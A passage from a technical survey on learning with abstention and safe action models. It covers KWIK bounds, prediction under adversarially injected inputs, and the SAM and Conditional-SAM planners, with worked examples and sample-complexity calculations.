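The last row shows the halving algorithm, which always answers. Nearly all of the reduction in "I don't know" answers comes from allowing the first mistake, so a designer who can tolerate one error, perhaps because a person can repair the damage once, gets most of the benefit.

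These bounds depend only on the size of the class, but classes of the same size can differ greatly. Li and colleagues left open whether some "dimension" of a hypothesis class determines how many abstentions are needed to learn it. Zhang and Chaudhuri found such a dimension for yes-or-no outputs. The ordinary *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that always answers. The *extended Littlestone dimension*, ELdim(H, k), is the total number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that makes at most k mistakes.

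For a finite class it can be computed by working backwards from the end of the game. Let V be the version space, and let V[x, y] be the part of it that gives output y for input x. If V has one member, the dimension is 0. Otherwise, with x ranging over the inputs on which V disagrees,

- ELdim(V, 0) = 1 + max over x and y of ELdim(V[x, y], 0);
- ELdim(V, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min( ELdim(V[x, y], k − 1), ELdim(V[x, not y], k) ), for k ≥ 1.

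The adversary chooses the input x and the label y that will do the most harm. In the second line, the learner has two sensible replies. If it guesses "not y", the adversary reveals y and the learner is allowed one fewer mistake from then on. If it abstains, the adversary reveals "not y". At every step, the learner chooses the reply that leaves the easier game, which gives an optimal algorithm.

For the four hypotheses about the flu medicine, the dimension is 2 whether the learner may make no mistakes or one, because there are only two kinds of patient to learn about and a mistake on one replaces an abstention. Rules of the form "the drug is safe except for at most three types of patient" are at the other extreme when the number of types is unlimited. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a learner allowed three mistakes on such a class never needs to abstain, because it can predict "safe" until it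 has met all three exceptions, but a learner allowed two or fewer may have to abstain without end.

Counting hypotheses is also impractical when there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Sayedi and colleagues therefore designed fast algorithms for particular classes. One is for disjunctions (rules joined by "or"), and it carries over to the machine with twenty switches if one swaps "yes" and "no". The learner sorts the switches into required, irrelevant and undecided, and looks at which ones are off:

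- If a required switch is off, the machine will certainly not run.
- If all the switches that are off are irrelevant, it certainly will.
- If exactly one undecided switch is off and the rest are irrelevant, the learner abstains, and the outcome settles that switch.
- If two or more undecided switches are off, and no required one, the learner predicts that the machine will not run.

When that last prediction is wrong, the machine has run with all those switches off, so none of them is required. Each mistake therefore settles at least two switches, and each abstention settles one. The learner can make at most ten mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 20 − 2M times. On the sequence that forced 184,756 abstentions in the KWIK model, it never abstains and is always right. A variant limits mistakes to a third of the number of switches but allows more abstentions. *Learning Disjunctions*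 (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2014) gives more fast algorithms for this trade-off between mistakes and abstentions.

### Ordinary inputs and planted ones

Some simple rules cannot be learned when an adversary picks the examples, even by a learner that may make many mistakes. Suppose a drug causes a reaction above a certain dose, and the cutoff could be any number between 0 and 1. An adversary can always pick a dose in the middle of the range that is still uncertain. A KWIK learner then abstains forever, and a learner that always answers can be wrong forever. The same cutoff is easy to learn if the doses are chosen at random, because few new doses fall between the largest dose already seen to be safe and the smallest already seen to be harmful.

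Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proposed a model between these extremes in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Ordinary, or *clean*, inputs come at random from a fixed distribution. An adversary can add any number of other inputs, but it cannot falsify the true outputs. The learner is penalized for every mistake but only for abstentions on clean inputs, and it never finds out which inputs were clean. Their examples are a doctor who sees symptoms outside their expertise and a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather. Abstaining is right in such cases, so it should not count against the learner. KWIK, by contrast, penalizes every abstention on a stream that may be entirely adversarial, and Goel and colleagues point out that its bounds can then be as large as the set of possible inputs.

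The difficulty of a class in this model depends on its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs to which its hypotheses can assign every possible combination of outputs. For a cutoff, d = 1, because no cutoff can make the lower of two doses harmful and the higher one safe. When the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, Goel and colleagues' algorithm has a total error that grows like d² log T over T rounds. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to at most d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3) mistakes and, in expectation, at most two abstentions on clean inputs. For a cutoff and a million rounds, that is at most 48 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary injects.

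The method uses the distribution to decide which uncertainties matter. For each input, the learner calculates how much uncertainty about clean inputs would remain after each possible answer. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so that a mistake at least removes a fixed share of the uncertainty. In the cutoff example, the learner guesses as long as a noticeable share of ordinary patients falls in the unsettled range. Once hardly any do, it abstains there. The adversary can keep asking about that range forever, but the learner isn't penalized for those abstentions.

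Total error can be much higher when the learner does not know the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some classes with d = 1, every learner must have a total error of at least order √T. The adversary in the proof divides a million rounds into about a thousand blocks. The inputs are clean in one block and planted in all the others, and the learner cannot tell which block is clean. In each block, about one input in a thousand has the answer "yes", and the learner has no way to recognize it until it appears. If the learner abstains, the abstention counts as an error only if the input was clean, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. If it predicts "no", the chance of a mistake is similar. Either way, the total error over the million rounds is on the order of a thousand.

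Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d in this harder setting. Mistakes and clean abstentions each grow roughly like T^(3/4), or about 32,000 of each in a million rounds, ignoring constants. By November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues had found the best possible trade-off, up to a constant factor. For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its clean abstentions to order d·T^(1−α). Here the adversary must fix its injections in advance. If it can react to the learner, comparable guarantees exist only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

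This trade-off is much harsher than the one for 10,000 hypotheses, where allowing a single mistake removed most of the abstentions. A learner that does not know the distribution has to accept about ten times as many mistakes to cut its clean abstentions tenfold. A learner that knows what ordinary cases look like does far better, but even its 48 mistakes may be too many if they are serious, and the adversary can influence where they fall.

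### "Unknown" as a reason to act

Li and colleagues abstracted KWIK from algorithms that explore, such as R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. They did not develop it for agents that hold back. R-max learns to collect reward in a world with finitely many states and actions. For each combination of a state and an action, it estimates the probability of every possible next state, and it treats the combination as known once it has enough observations. When it plans, it assumes that every unknown combination leads to the highest possible reward.

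If the plan keeps to known combinations, its predictions are accurate, and it is close to the best plan available because it scored higher than even the plans that relied on the inflated values of unknown combinations. If it leads to an unknown combination, the agent learns from it. The number of unknown combinations is limited, so R-max spends only a limited amount of time on poor plans.

A world with ten states and four actions has 40 state-action combinations and 400 probabilities to estimate. The coin formula gives 485 trials of each combination, or 19,400 in total, for an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence in all 400 estimates at once. R-max will run those trials wherever it has not yet ruled out a high reward, including with actions that might break the robot.

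A cautious agent can use the same learner as an agent like R-max but respond to ⊥ in the opposite way. If a flu patient has the rare blood type, the medicine's effect is unknown, so R-max would administer it and the cautious agent would withhold it. In the network of routes, Li and colleagues call a cost of zero "a safe thing to assume provisionally" for an unknown edge. This assumption is safe there because the worst outcome is one high-cost trip. An agent that refused to cross unknown edges would always take the middle route, at a cost of 13 each time, like the learner that guessed the wrong weights.

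In the KWIK model, the learner observes the true output after it abstains. R-max can arrange this because it responds to ⊥ by trying the action, but a cautious agent that refuses to act does not see what the action would have done. Its situation is closer to what Blanchard and colleagues call censored feedback, where the learner sees the true output only if it made a prediction. Their algorithms achieve nearly the same guarantees under censored feedback, but they do so by guessing, sometimes wrongly.

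An agent that acts only when its surviving hypotheses agree on the outcome cannot learn from the outcomes of its own actions. If the true hypothesis is among them, the outcome is always the one they all predicted, so it eliminates none of them. The agent's version space stays the same, and it keeps refusing whatever it refused at the start. New evidence has to come from outside, for example from a person who takes over when the agent refuses, or from records of what others did. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, describes agents that learn both from a teacher's demonstrations and from their own exploration, using a mixture of KWIK and mistake-bound learning. Where exploration is too dangerous, an agent can learn only from the demonstrations.

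## Action models that permit only predictable actions

An agent that learns only from demonstrations starts with a set of trajectories, which record states and the actions taken between them. Stern and Juba assume that a person or another program produced these trajectories by solving problems in the same domain. The trajectories contain no failures, and the agent may not experiment. It must build an action model, which lists each action's preconditions and effects, from these trajectories, then use it to plan for starts and goals that nobody demonstrated.

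Treat a state s as the set of facts that hold in it. Let pre(a) be the real preconditions of action a, and let a(s) be the state that really results from taking a in s. Write preₗ(a) and aₗ(s) for the same things according to the learned model. The learned model is *safe* if, for every state s and action a,

preₗ(a) ⊆ s implies that pre(a) ⊆ s and aₗ(s) = a(s).

In a safe action model, whenever the model permits an action, the agent can take it and the result is exactly the predicted state. A plan is a sequence of such actions, so any plan that reaches its goal in the model also reaches it in reality. The definition sets no requirement for actions the model forbids, so a model that forbids every action is safe.

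### Strict preconditions from successful records

Stern and Juba describe a state with variables that each take one of a few values. They cut the trajectories into triplets ⟨s, a, s′⟩, made up of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. Two observations then bound what the action can be like. Its preconditions held every time somebody took it, so they are all among the facts common to the recorded states before it. And any fact that held afterwards but not before must be one of its effects. In symbols, with both operations running over all recorded triplets for a,

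pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s  and  ⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a).

The learned model uses the strictest preconditions and fewest effects that fit these bounds, so preₗ(a) = ⋂ s and effₗ(a) = ⋃ (s′ \ s). This is the pessimistic boundary from the washing machine example, computed for every action. An ordinary planning program then uses the learned model to search for a plan.

Their example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. One variable gives the truck's location. The other gives the package's location, which can also be "on the truck". In the first trajectory the truck starts at A, drives to B, picks up the package there, drives to C and unloads it. Each action occurs once, so the entire state before it becomes its precondition:

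| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| drive from A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at B |
| load at B | truck at B, package at B | package on truck |
| drive from B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at C |
| unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | package at C |

With this model, the planner can only repeat the demonstration or join it partway through. It can't send an empty truck from B to C. The second trajectory includes the same two drives with the package in other places, so the package's location is no longer a precondition for either drive. The planner can now combine steps from the two records. For example, it can drive a package already on the truck at A to C and unload it. It still can't load a package at A until a trajectory includes that action.

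### Why the predictions are exact

Half of the safety proof is to show that the agent can take an action whenever its learned preconditions hold. This follows immediately, because the learned preconditions include all the real ones.

The other half concerns effects that the records might not have revealed. After the first trajectory, the learner can't rule out that driving from A to B also moves the package to B, wherever it was before, because the package was at B all along. But for the same reason, "package at B" is a learned precondition. The model therefore permits the drive only when the package is already at B, and then the hidden effect would change nothing.

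This works for every variable. An effect can stay hidden only if its result already held before every recorded use of the action, and in that case the learned model requires that result as a precondition. The second trajectory includes the drive with the package staying somewhere else, so it both removes the precondition and rules out the hidden effect.

The argument holds for any number of trajectories, but it requires complete and accurate records, and actions that have the same effects every time. Suppose the records for the flu medicine cover two patients. One had ordinary blood and no allergic reaction before or after treatment. The other had the rare blood type and was already having a reaction when treated. Because the patients differed in both blood type and whether they were already having a reaction, neither condition remains in the preconditions. The model would permit the drug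 for a patient with the rare type who is not yet having a reaction, and would wrongly predict that none will follow. Conditional effects therefore need a different method, such as the Conditional-SAM algorithm of Mordoch and colleagues. Quantities and chance also complicate learning. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) keeps the same definition of safety for numbers, but only if the learning involves no numerical errors.

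### How often the planner finds nothing

Stern and Juba assume that the demonstrated problems and the new ones come from the same unknown distribution. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values that any variable can take. If the number m of trajectories satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d) · (|A|/ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner finds a plan for all but a fraction ε of new solvable problems. With two-valued variables, 10 actions, 20 variables, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives

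m ≥ 1.386 × 100 × (20 + 8.64) ≈ 3,971,

or about 4,000 trajectories. Halving ε doubles the number. Doubling the number of variables raises it to about 6,700, and making δ a hundred times smaller raises it only to about 4,900.

Every plan this planner finds will work, even if it was trained on only three trajectories or on four thousand unrepresentative ones, so ε and δ do not measure the danger of a plan failing. With such poor training data, the planner will often find no plan. Its plans will also work if the problems change after training, though it may find plans for fewer of them. An ordinary PAC learner may make more mistakes after such a change.

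The planner can miss a plan in two ways. A necessary action may never have appeared in the records, or its learned preconditions may still be too strict. The proof ignores actions that appear in fewer than a fraction ε/(2|A|) of trajectories, because all of them together matter for at most ε/2 of the problems. The remaining actions will very probably turn up. To deal with strictness, the proof counts the possible sets of preconditions for all the actions, at most d^(|X|·|A|), and shows that one which blocks too many problems is unlikely to survive m random trajectories. In the worked case there are 2²⁰⁰ such sets, but only the logarithm of that number enters the bound. (The count is slightly too low, since it leaves out preconditions that ignore a variable. Counting them gives 3²⁰⁰ sets and, by the same argument, about 4,500 trajectories.)

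Conjunctions were much harder to learn in the KWIK model, but nearly all of the learner's abstentions came from trying to become certain that the answer was "no". A planner never needs that certainty, because it leaves out both impossible actions and actions not yet proven possible.

The action model also needs to serve only problems like those in the records. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) recall that a learner exploring on its own may need a number of trials exponential in the number of facts to open a simple combination lock. Someone who knows the combination can demonstrate it once. The planner then has an action that opens the lock, with that combination among its preconditions, and doesn't need to learn what the other combinations do. If none of the demonstrators could open the lock, the planner can't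 either. Stern and Juba accept this limit and say that when the records come from a planner with limited abilities, their guarantee is relative to what that planner could solve.

A user can easily be wrong to conclude that no plan exists when the planner finds none. Suppose 90 percent of problems are solvable and the planner misses a tenth of those. Out of 100 problems, it solves 81 and fails on 19, and 9 of the 19 had a solution. Stern and Juba work out how small ε must be to keep the share of failures that had a solution below a chosen level. For a level of 5 percent, ε must be about 0.006, and the worked example then requires about 68,000 trajectories.

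### Learning an action once for all objects

The planner in the truck example treats driving from A to B and driving from B to C as unrelated actions. It would have to learn each route separately, and a model learned with eight blocks to stack would be useless with nine. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, remove this limitation with *SAM learning* (for "safe action model"). It learns parameterized actions such as drive(truck, from, to), which apply to any truck and any two places. For each action, SAM starts with every literal that one can state about the parameters as a precondition, and with no effects. It then goes through the recorded steps:

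- If a literal did not hold before the action, SAM removes it from the preconditions.
- If a literal held after the action but not before, SAM adds it to the effects.

SAM can learn the whole driving action from one trajectory in which a truck drives from A to B and then to C. Guaranteeing ε = δ = 0.05 in this domain takes 324 trajectories, regardless of the number of trucks and locations. For one truck, one package and three locations, which Juba and colleagues count as ten separate actions, the earlier formula gives about 5,900 trajectories, and this number rises with each added location.

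SAM learns faster because it has fewer hypotheses to rule out. The package is not a parameter of the driving action, so SAM assumes that the package does not affect driving. The earlier planner needed a second trajectory to establish this. If a loaded truck could not move, SAM would still permit the drive. The guarantee therefore holds only if each action depends on nothing but its named parameters.

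The basic algorithm also assumes that each parameter stands for a different object. Suppose the action clean(x, y) was recorded only once, with the same plate as both x and y. The plate ended up clean, but the action might clean x, y or both. An extended version of SAM permits the action only where the difference doesn't matter, for example when both objects are already clean. This may require exponentially many variants of an action.

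Juba and colleagues prove that no learner can permit more actions than SAM without giving up safety. SAM keeps a precondition only if it held in every recorded state before the action, so some model that fits the records requires it, and that model may be the true one. Many other algorithms look only for a model that fits the records, which is a much weaker condition. A model with the right effects and no preconditions fits any set of successful trajectories, but its plans may include steps that the agent can't carry out.

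Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, giving it recorded steps one at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the true one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and the twelfth, about parking cars, took two. A sliding-tile puzzle took one step. For the largest parking problem, SAM needed 72 steps, compared with 98 for FAMA, an earlier algorithm without a safety guarantee. For the largest floor in a domain where robots paint tiles, SAM needed 16 steps and FAMA needed 52.

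One or two trajectories is far fewer than the bounds require, partly because the benchmarks are easy. Juba and colleagues chose domains where different parameters always stand for different objects. Aineto and Scala report that in the original versions of their four competition domains, successful demonstrations added no new information after the second problem. The experimenters also had the true model, so they could see when SAM had reached it. SAM could not have determined this from its data, because successes alone can never rule out that an action has no preconditions.

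### Sound and complete models from one version space

Aineto and Scala's algorithm, VSLAM, can detect when it has finished learning because it also learns from failed attempts. For each action, it keeps one version space for the preconditions and another for the effects, and it stores each as a pair of boundaries. When the two boundaries meet, only the correct hypothesis is left. If a version space becomes empty, either the records contain errors or the hypothesis class never included the correct hypothesis.

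An action model can be judged by the transitions ⟨s, a, s′⟩ it allows. A *sound* model allows only real transitions, which is the same condition as safety. A *complete* model allows every real transition, and perhaps others that never happen. The pessimistic boundaries yield the best possible sound model, whose transitions are exactly those that all the surviving models share. SAM therefore follows the unanimity rule without listing the hypotheses.

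The optimistic boundaries yield the best complete model, which allows whatever at least one surviving model allows. To express it, Aineto and Scala need actions with alternative sets of preconditions and several possible outcomes. After the truck's first trajectory, the complete model allows the drive from A to B in any state, and one possible outcome is that the package appears at B. Using both models makes the agent's refusals more informative. If the sound model contains a plan, the agent can carry it out. If only the complete model contains a plan, the agent should not carry it out because it lacks evidence, though more demonstrations might help. If even the complete model contains no plan, the problem is unsolvable.

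Aineto and Scala tested both models on four competition domains. They solved 20 random problems in each and recorded the steps as successes, then collected failures by trying random actions in the states they had visited. To make learning harder, they added extra parameters to the actions, which produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct successful demonstrations. They used half of the data for training and half for testing. They rated each model by its F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of accepted transitions that are real) and *recall* (the share of real transitions that the model accepts). A sound model always has perfect precision, and a complete model always has perfect recall.

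The complete model generally scored higher early in training, and the sound model overtook it later. The sound model did better in a block-stacking domain, where the data contained 66 successes and 882 failures. The complete model did well in domains with a more even mix, such as a satellite domain with 64 successes and 166 failures. Aineto and Scala conclude that the models complement each other. However, the complete model's early lead is no reason to act on it, because the F1 score treats wrongly permitting an action and wrongly refusing one as equally bad, and these errors are not equally bad for the robots inside a patient's body that Stern and Juba have in mind.

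An agent that can tolerate some failures may use both a safe action model and an optimistic one. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) describes NOAM, an algorithm that maintains both models, uses the optimistic one to explore, and learns from its own successes and failures.

### Predictable is not harmless

As the flu medicine showed, a safe model may permit a harmful action if it predicts the harm correctly. Its exact predictions prevent harm only if someone supplies rules to enforce. Suppose the road from B to C runs through somebody's garden, and a third variable records whether the garden is intact. In the first trajectory, the truck flattens the garden. The model then correctly learns that the action has two effects, "truck at C" and "garden flattened". If the goal is only to have the package at C, the planner will send the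 truck through the next intact garden too.

To prevent this, the designer can add "garden intact" to the goal, or reject any plan that passes through a state with a flattened garden. Since each predicted state is exact, a plan that passes this check will also leave the real garden intact. If the model merely fits the records, a plan could pass the same check and still flatten the garden. Juba and Stern extend this guarantee to actions with random outcomes. The probability bounds in their learned model also hold in the real domain, so a planner can rely on them.

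However, the designer may not think to add such a condition. Writing an action model by hand requires listing every effect in it, but a designer who lets a program learn the model may never read that list, and may ask only for the package to be at C.

The model also needs a variable that describes the harm. If no variable describes the garden, the truck can flatten it without making any prediction false, because "exactly the predicted state" then covers only the truck and the package. Adding variables seems to take relatively little extra data, since twenty more raised the number of trajectories from 4,000 to 6,700, but the records have to contain their values. Le, Juba and Stern (2024) point out in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* that if a fact's value is always missing, no safe model can permit any action, because every action might depend on that fact. If nobody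 has measured a harm, the agent can therefore act only if the designer leaves that harm out of the model, and it may then cause the harm without predicting it.

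## Conditional effects and the evidence they demand

Even records that contain every relevant fact may not show how an action's effects depend on those facts. The safety proof for Stern and Juba's planner covers only unconditional effects, which can stay hidden only if their results already held. A conditional effect can also stay hidden because its condition was not met. The planner therefore went wrong on the records of two flu patients who were given a drug. The first had ordinary blood, so the drug caused no reaction, and the second had a rare blood type but was already having a reaction. Neither record could show that the drug causes reactions in people with the rare type.

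To be certain that an action will have no unseen side effect, an agent has to rule out every antecedent that holds in the current state. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a patient, a reaction to a drug may depend on up to three of them, and nobody on record has reacted. The agent can be certain that this patient won't react only if, for each of the 120 possible sets of three facts, someone on record with the same three facts took the drug. If a reaction could depend on at most two facts, the agent would have to check 45 pairs, and if it could depend on only one, ten single facts. One past patient who took the drug and matched this one on all ten facts would be enough, but such matches become rarer as the records include more facts.

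### Three assumptions and four rules

Conditional-SAM, the algorithm of Mordoch and colleagues, does this checking for every action and every literal that the action might make true. It relies on three assumptions:

- The records are complete and free of errors.
- For each action, a literal has at most one antecedent. The drug cannot cause a reaction in people with the rare blood type and also, separately, in people who are short of sleep.
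- No antecedent has more than n literals, and somebody tells the algorithm what n is. Mordoch and colleagues argue that choosing this limit is much easier for a human than writing out the whole action model.

For each action and literal, the algorithm starts with a list of every antecedent of up to n literals, plus the trivial antecedent "true". It then applies four rules to each recorded step. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the rules with n = 1 and three unnamed facts, which can stand for "has flu", "has ordinary blood" and "is having a reaction" in the flu drug example. In the recorded step, a patient with flu, ordinary blood and no reaction takes the drug. Afterwards the flu is gone and nothing else has changed.

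1. *Not a precondition.* A literal that was false before the action is not one of its preconditions. The drug therefore doesn't require the patient to be free of flu, to have the rare blood type or to be having a reaction.
2. *Not a result.* If a literal is false after the action, no antecedent that held beforehand can produce it. The patient is not having a reaction, so "true", "flu", "ordinary blood" and "no reaction" do not trigger one. By the same reasoning, they do not trigger flu or change the blood type to the rare one.
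3. *Must be an effect.* If a literal was false before and true afterwards, the action produced it, and the antecedent was something that held beforehand. So the drug cures flu, at least for patients who share some feature with this one.
4. *Not an antecedent.* If a literal became true, a condition that did not hold beforehand cannot be part of its antecedent. The cure therefore doesn't depend on having the rare blood type or on having a reaction.

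With n = 1 there are seven possible antecedents and six possible results, so there are 42 pairs. This step rules out fifteen of them, twelve by the second rule and three by the fourth. (One of the fifteen, "no flu" producing "no flu", could never have changed anything.) The fourth rule works only if the cure has a single antecedent. If it could have several alternative antecedents, one successful cure would show that one of them held but would not exclude the others.

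### Already true, none or all

After processing the records, the algorithm builds an action model from what is left. It keeps the literals that held before every recorded use of the action as ordinary preconditions. It then adds a precondition for each literal whose remaining candidate antecedents could lead to different predictions.

Mordoch and colleagues give an example with three literals. Suppose pressing a button can start a pump. The pump started when the valve was open and the tank was full, and it did not start when the valve was closed and the tank was not full. The two remaining candidates for the antecedent are "valve open" and "tank full". Write l₁ for "pump running", l₂ for "valve open" and l₃ for "tank full". The learned precondition is

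l₁ ∨ (¬l₂ ∧ ¬l₃) ∨ (l₂ ∧ l₃),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The agent may press the button if the pump is already running, if neither candidate holds, or if both hold. The learned effect is ⟨l₂ ∧ l₃, l₁⟩. Of the eight possible states, the model permits the action in six. It forbids the action when the pump is off and exactly one candidate holds, because then the candidates disagree about whether the pump will start.

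The learned effect describes the pump incorrectly because its antecedent contains two literals, and the real antecedent is only one of them. But the model never applies the effect where this error would matter.

If the action never produces a given literal in the records, the effect may not exist, so the algorithm does not let the agent act just because all the candidate antecedents hold. The agent can then act only if the literal is already true or if no candidate antecedent holds.

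On the two flu patients that misled Stern and Juba's planner, this gives a more cautious model. "Rare blood" is still a candidate antecedent for a reaction, because the only recorded patient with that type was reacting from the start. The model therefore forbids the drug for someone with the rare type who is not yet reacting. It also forbids the drug for someone with ordinary blood who is already reacting, partly because the drug might stop the reaction, and a safe action model must predict even good effects exactly. The algorithm also isn't given the fact that a drug can't change a person's blood type, so it has to guard against that possibility too. The model ends up permitting the drug for only the two kinds of flu patient in the records, while Stern and Juba's planner would permit it for all four.

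The safety proof relies on the algorithm never removing a true antecedent from its lists if the three assumptions hold. Producing a literal that is already true changes nothing. If none of the candidates hold, the true antecedent doesn't hold either, so the effect can't occur. If all the candidates for an observed effect hold, the true one does too, so the effect occurs as predicted. This is the unanimity rule, applied separately to each literal the action might produce.

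### How many trajectories the guarantee requires

Mordoch and colleagues prove a bound for problems and demonstrations drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Let |F| be the number of facts (planners call them *fluents*) and |A| the number of actions. If the number m of trajectories satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln 3 · |F||A| + 2 ln 2 · |F||A| · (2e|F|/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ) ),

where e ≈ 2.718, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model contains a plan for a new problem with probability at least 1 − ε. As with the earlier planners, ε and δ concern only missing plans.

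The proof relies on how the model is corrected. If the current model forbids a step that appears in a demonstration, processing that step deletes the unnecessary preconditions or candidate antecedents that caused the refusal. A set of preconditions and candidate antecedents that blocks more than a fraction ε of the demonstrated plans therefore survives m random trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The remaining step is to count how many such sets there could be.

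Each action can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3^(|F||A|) possible sets of preconditions and the first term of the bound. The second term is far larger because the algorithm keeps a list of candidates for each action and literal, and any subset of the original list might be left. A list of 201 candidates has 2²⁰¹ subsets, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 201, so the bound grows with the number of candidates itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound for unanimous hypotheses contained the full size of the class for the same reason.

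With ten facts, five actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Longest antecedent (n) | Candidate antecedents for each literal | Trajectories required by the bound | Trajectories with an exact count of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | about 38,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2 | 201 | about 510,000 | about 140,000 |
| 3 | 1,161 | about 4.1 million | about 805,000 |

The last column is lower because the published formula replaces the exact number of candidates with a simpler expression that overestimates it. Even so, each additional literal multiplies the number of trajectories required by five to ten. If no action had conditional effects, only the first and last terms would remain, and about 580 trajectories would be enough. Juba and colleagues used the same kind of count to obtain their bound for SAM, which grows only linearly with the size of the model.

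The requirement grows in proportion to the number of actions and to 1/ε, and a smaller δ barely affects it. Doubling the number of facts multiplies the requirement by about 2^(n+1), so with n = 2, going from ten facts to twenty raises it from 510,000 to about 4.1 million. For Stern and Juba's planner, going from twenty variables to forty raised the requirement only from about 4,000 to 6,700. A designer who wants the model to cover more possible harms, such as a flattened garden, therefore needs much more evidence for each extra fact once effects can be conditional.

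The bound does not depend on how many conditional effects actually exist. A drug with no side effects requires as much data as a drug with several, because the agent can't know in advance that there are none and needs the data to rule them out. Mordoch and colleagues note that the algorithm's memory use and running time do not depend on the number of effects either. They too grow exponentially with n, because the algorithm has to store all the candidates and check them against every recorded step.

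### Why no safe learner can avoid the cost

A better algorithm could not change how the number of required demonstrations grows. Mordoch and colleagues prove this using an artificial world that has no conditional effects, where any learner that guarantees safety still needs an enormous number of demonstrations.

Each problem has three groups of facts, called *goal*, *flag* and *forbidden*. Every action has its own goal fact, which it makes true without changing anything else. At the start, all the goal facts are false. Exactly n flag facts, chosen at random, are true, and the agent does not control them. All the forbidden facts are true except one, also chosen at random. In a fraction 4ε of problems, the agent must make one particular goal fact true while keeping the other goal facts and the false forbidden fact false. The correct plan is then to take the one action that makes that goal fact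 true. In the other problems, the agent has nothing to do.

The learner doesn't know that the buttons are harmless. Suppose it faces a combination of button, silent alarm and switches that is not in its records. Perhaps this button sets off this alarm when exactly these n switches are on. Every record is consistent with that possibility:

- If the demonstrator pressed a different button, the record reveals nothing about this one.
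- If a different set of n switches was on, at least one of the n in question was off, and the suspected effect could not have occurred.
- If a different alarm was the silent one, this alarm was already sounding, and nobody could have noticed the button setting it off.

A safe learner must therefore refuse to press the button. Pressing another would light the wrong lamp, and no action turns a lamp off. So the agent can solve a problem only if the records contain the problem's exact combination. Problems with a lamp to light make up a fraction 4ε of the total, so to fail on no more than a fraction ε of all problems, the agent may miss at most a quarter of the combinations.

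With five buttons, ten switches and ten alarms, there are 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 combinations if one switch is on at a time, 2,250 if two are on and 6,000 if three are on. With three on, the learner must see 4,500 of the 6,000. If ε = 0.1, only 40 percent of demonstrations involve a lamp, and many of those repeat combinations already seen, so the learner needs about 21,000 demonstrations on average to see 4,500 different combinations.

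For any fixed n, the number of combinations grows in proportion to |A| · |F|^(n+1), as does the main term in the bound for Conditional-SAM. Mordoch and colleagues call their algorithm asymptotically optimal in this sense. But the constants differ greatly. In the control room, the bound for Conditional-SAM is about 160 times the number from the lower-bound argument with one switch on, about 1,200 times with two, and roughly 9,000 times with three, when it reaches about 190 million trajectories. A better algorithm or a tighter proof might greatly reduce the figures in the table, but neither could remove the exponential dependence on n.

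Without a limit on n, learning becomes impractical even in small worlds. Twenty switches with ten on have 184,756 possible settings, the same number as in the twenty-switch machine on which the KWIK learner failed. With five buttons and twenty alarms, there are about 18.5 million combinations. A single demonstration was enough for the combination lock, but it does not help here because each new problem has its own switch setting, and the agent has to act in states that nobody has demonstrated.

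These are worst-case figures. The control room maximizes the variety of relevant states, with every switch setting equally likely and each alarm equally likely to be the silent one. In ordinary work, many combinations of facts never occur, so a learner doesn't need evidence about them. On the benchmark domains of Mordoch and colleagues, which had antecedents of up to three literals, fewer than a hundred recorded plans were usually enough to learn nearly exact preconditions. The bounds still explain why an agent can do well on routine cases and then refuse an unusual one, even after thousands of successes and when every fact about the new case is familiar on its own.

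### Alternative antecedents

In real domains, an effect often has more than one possible cause, as when the flu drug causes a reaction in patients who have the rare blood type *or* are short of sleep. Planning researchers call such a condition a *disjunctive antecedent*, and Conditional-SAM's second assumption excludes it.

The fourth rule is then unsafe. Suppose the records show that tired patients react to the drug whatever their blood type, and rested patients with ordinary blood do not. The one rested patient with the rare type was already having a reaction when treatment began. If a reaction has only one cause, the cause must be tiredness, because a tired patient with ordinary blood reacted. The rule removes "rare blood" from the list of candidates. The model then permits the drug for a rested patient with the rare type and wrongly predicts no reaction.

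Mordoch and colleagues propose allowing for alternative causes by dropping the assumption and adding combinations joined by "or" to the list of candidates. With ten facts and n = 1, the original algorithm considers 21 antecedents for each literal. Allowing any "or" of single literals raises that to about 59,000, and the algorithm would have to eliminate all the wrong ones before it could settle on the right one. Mordoch and colleagues judged this impractical and omitted the feature, noting that none of the available benchmark domains needed it. That is reasonable for benchmarks, but many effects in medicine and household robotics have several independent causes.

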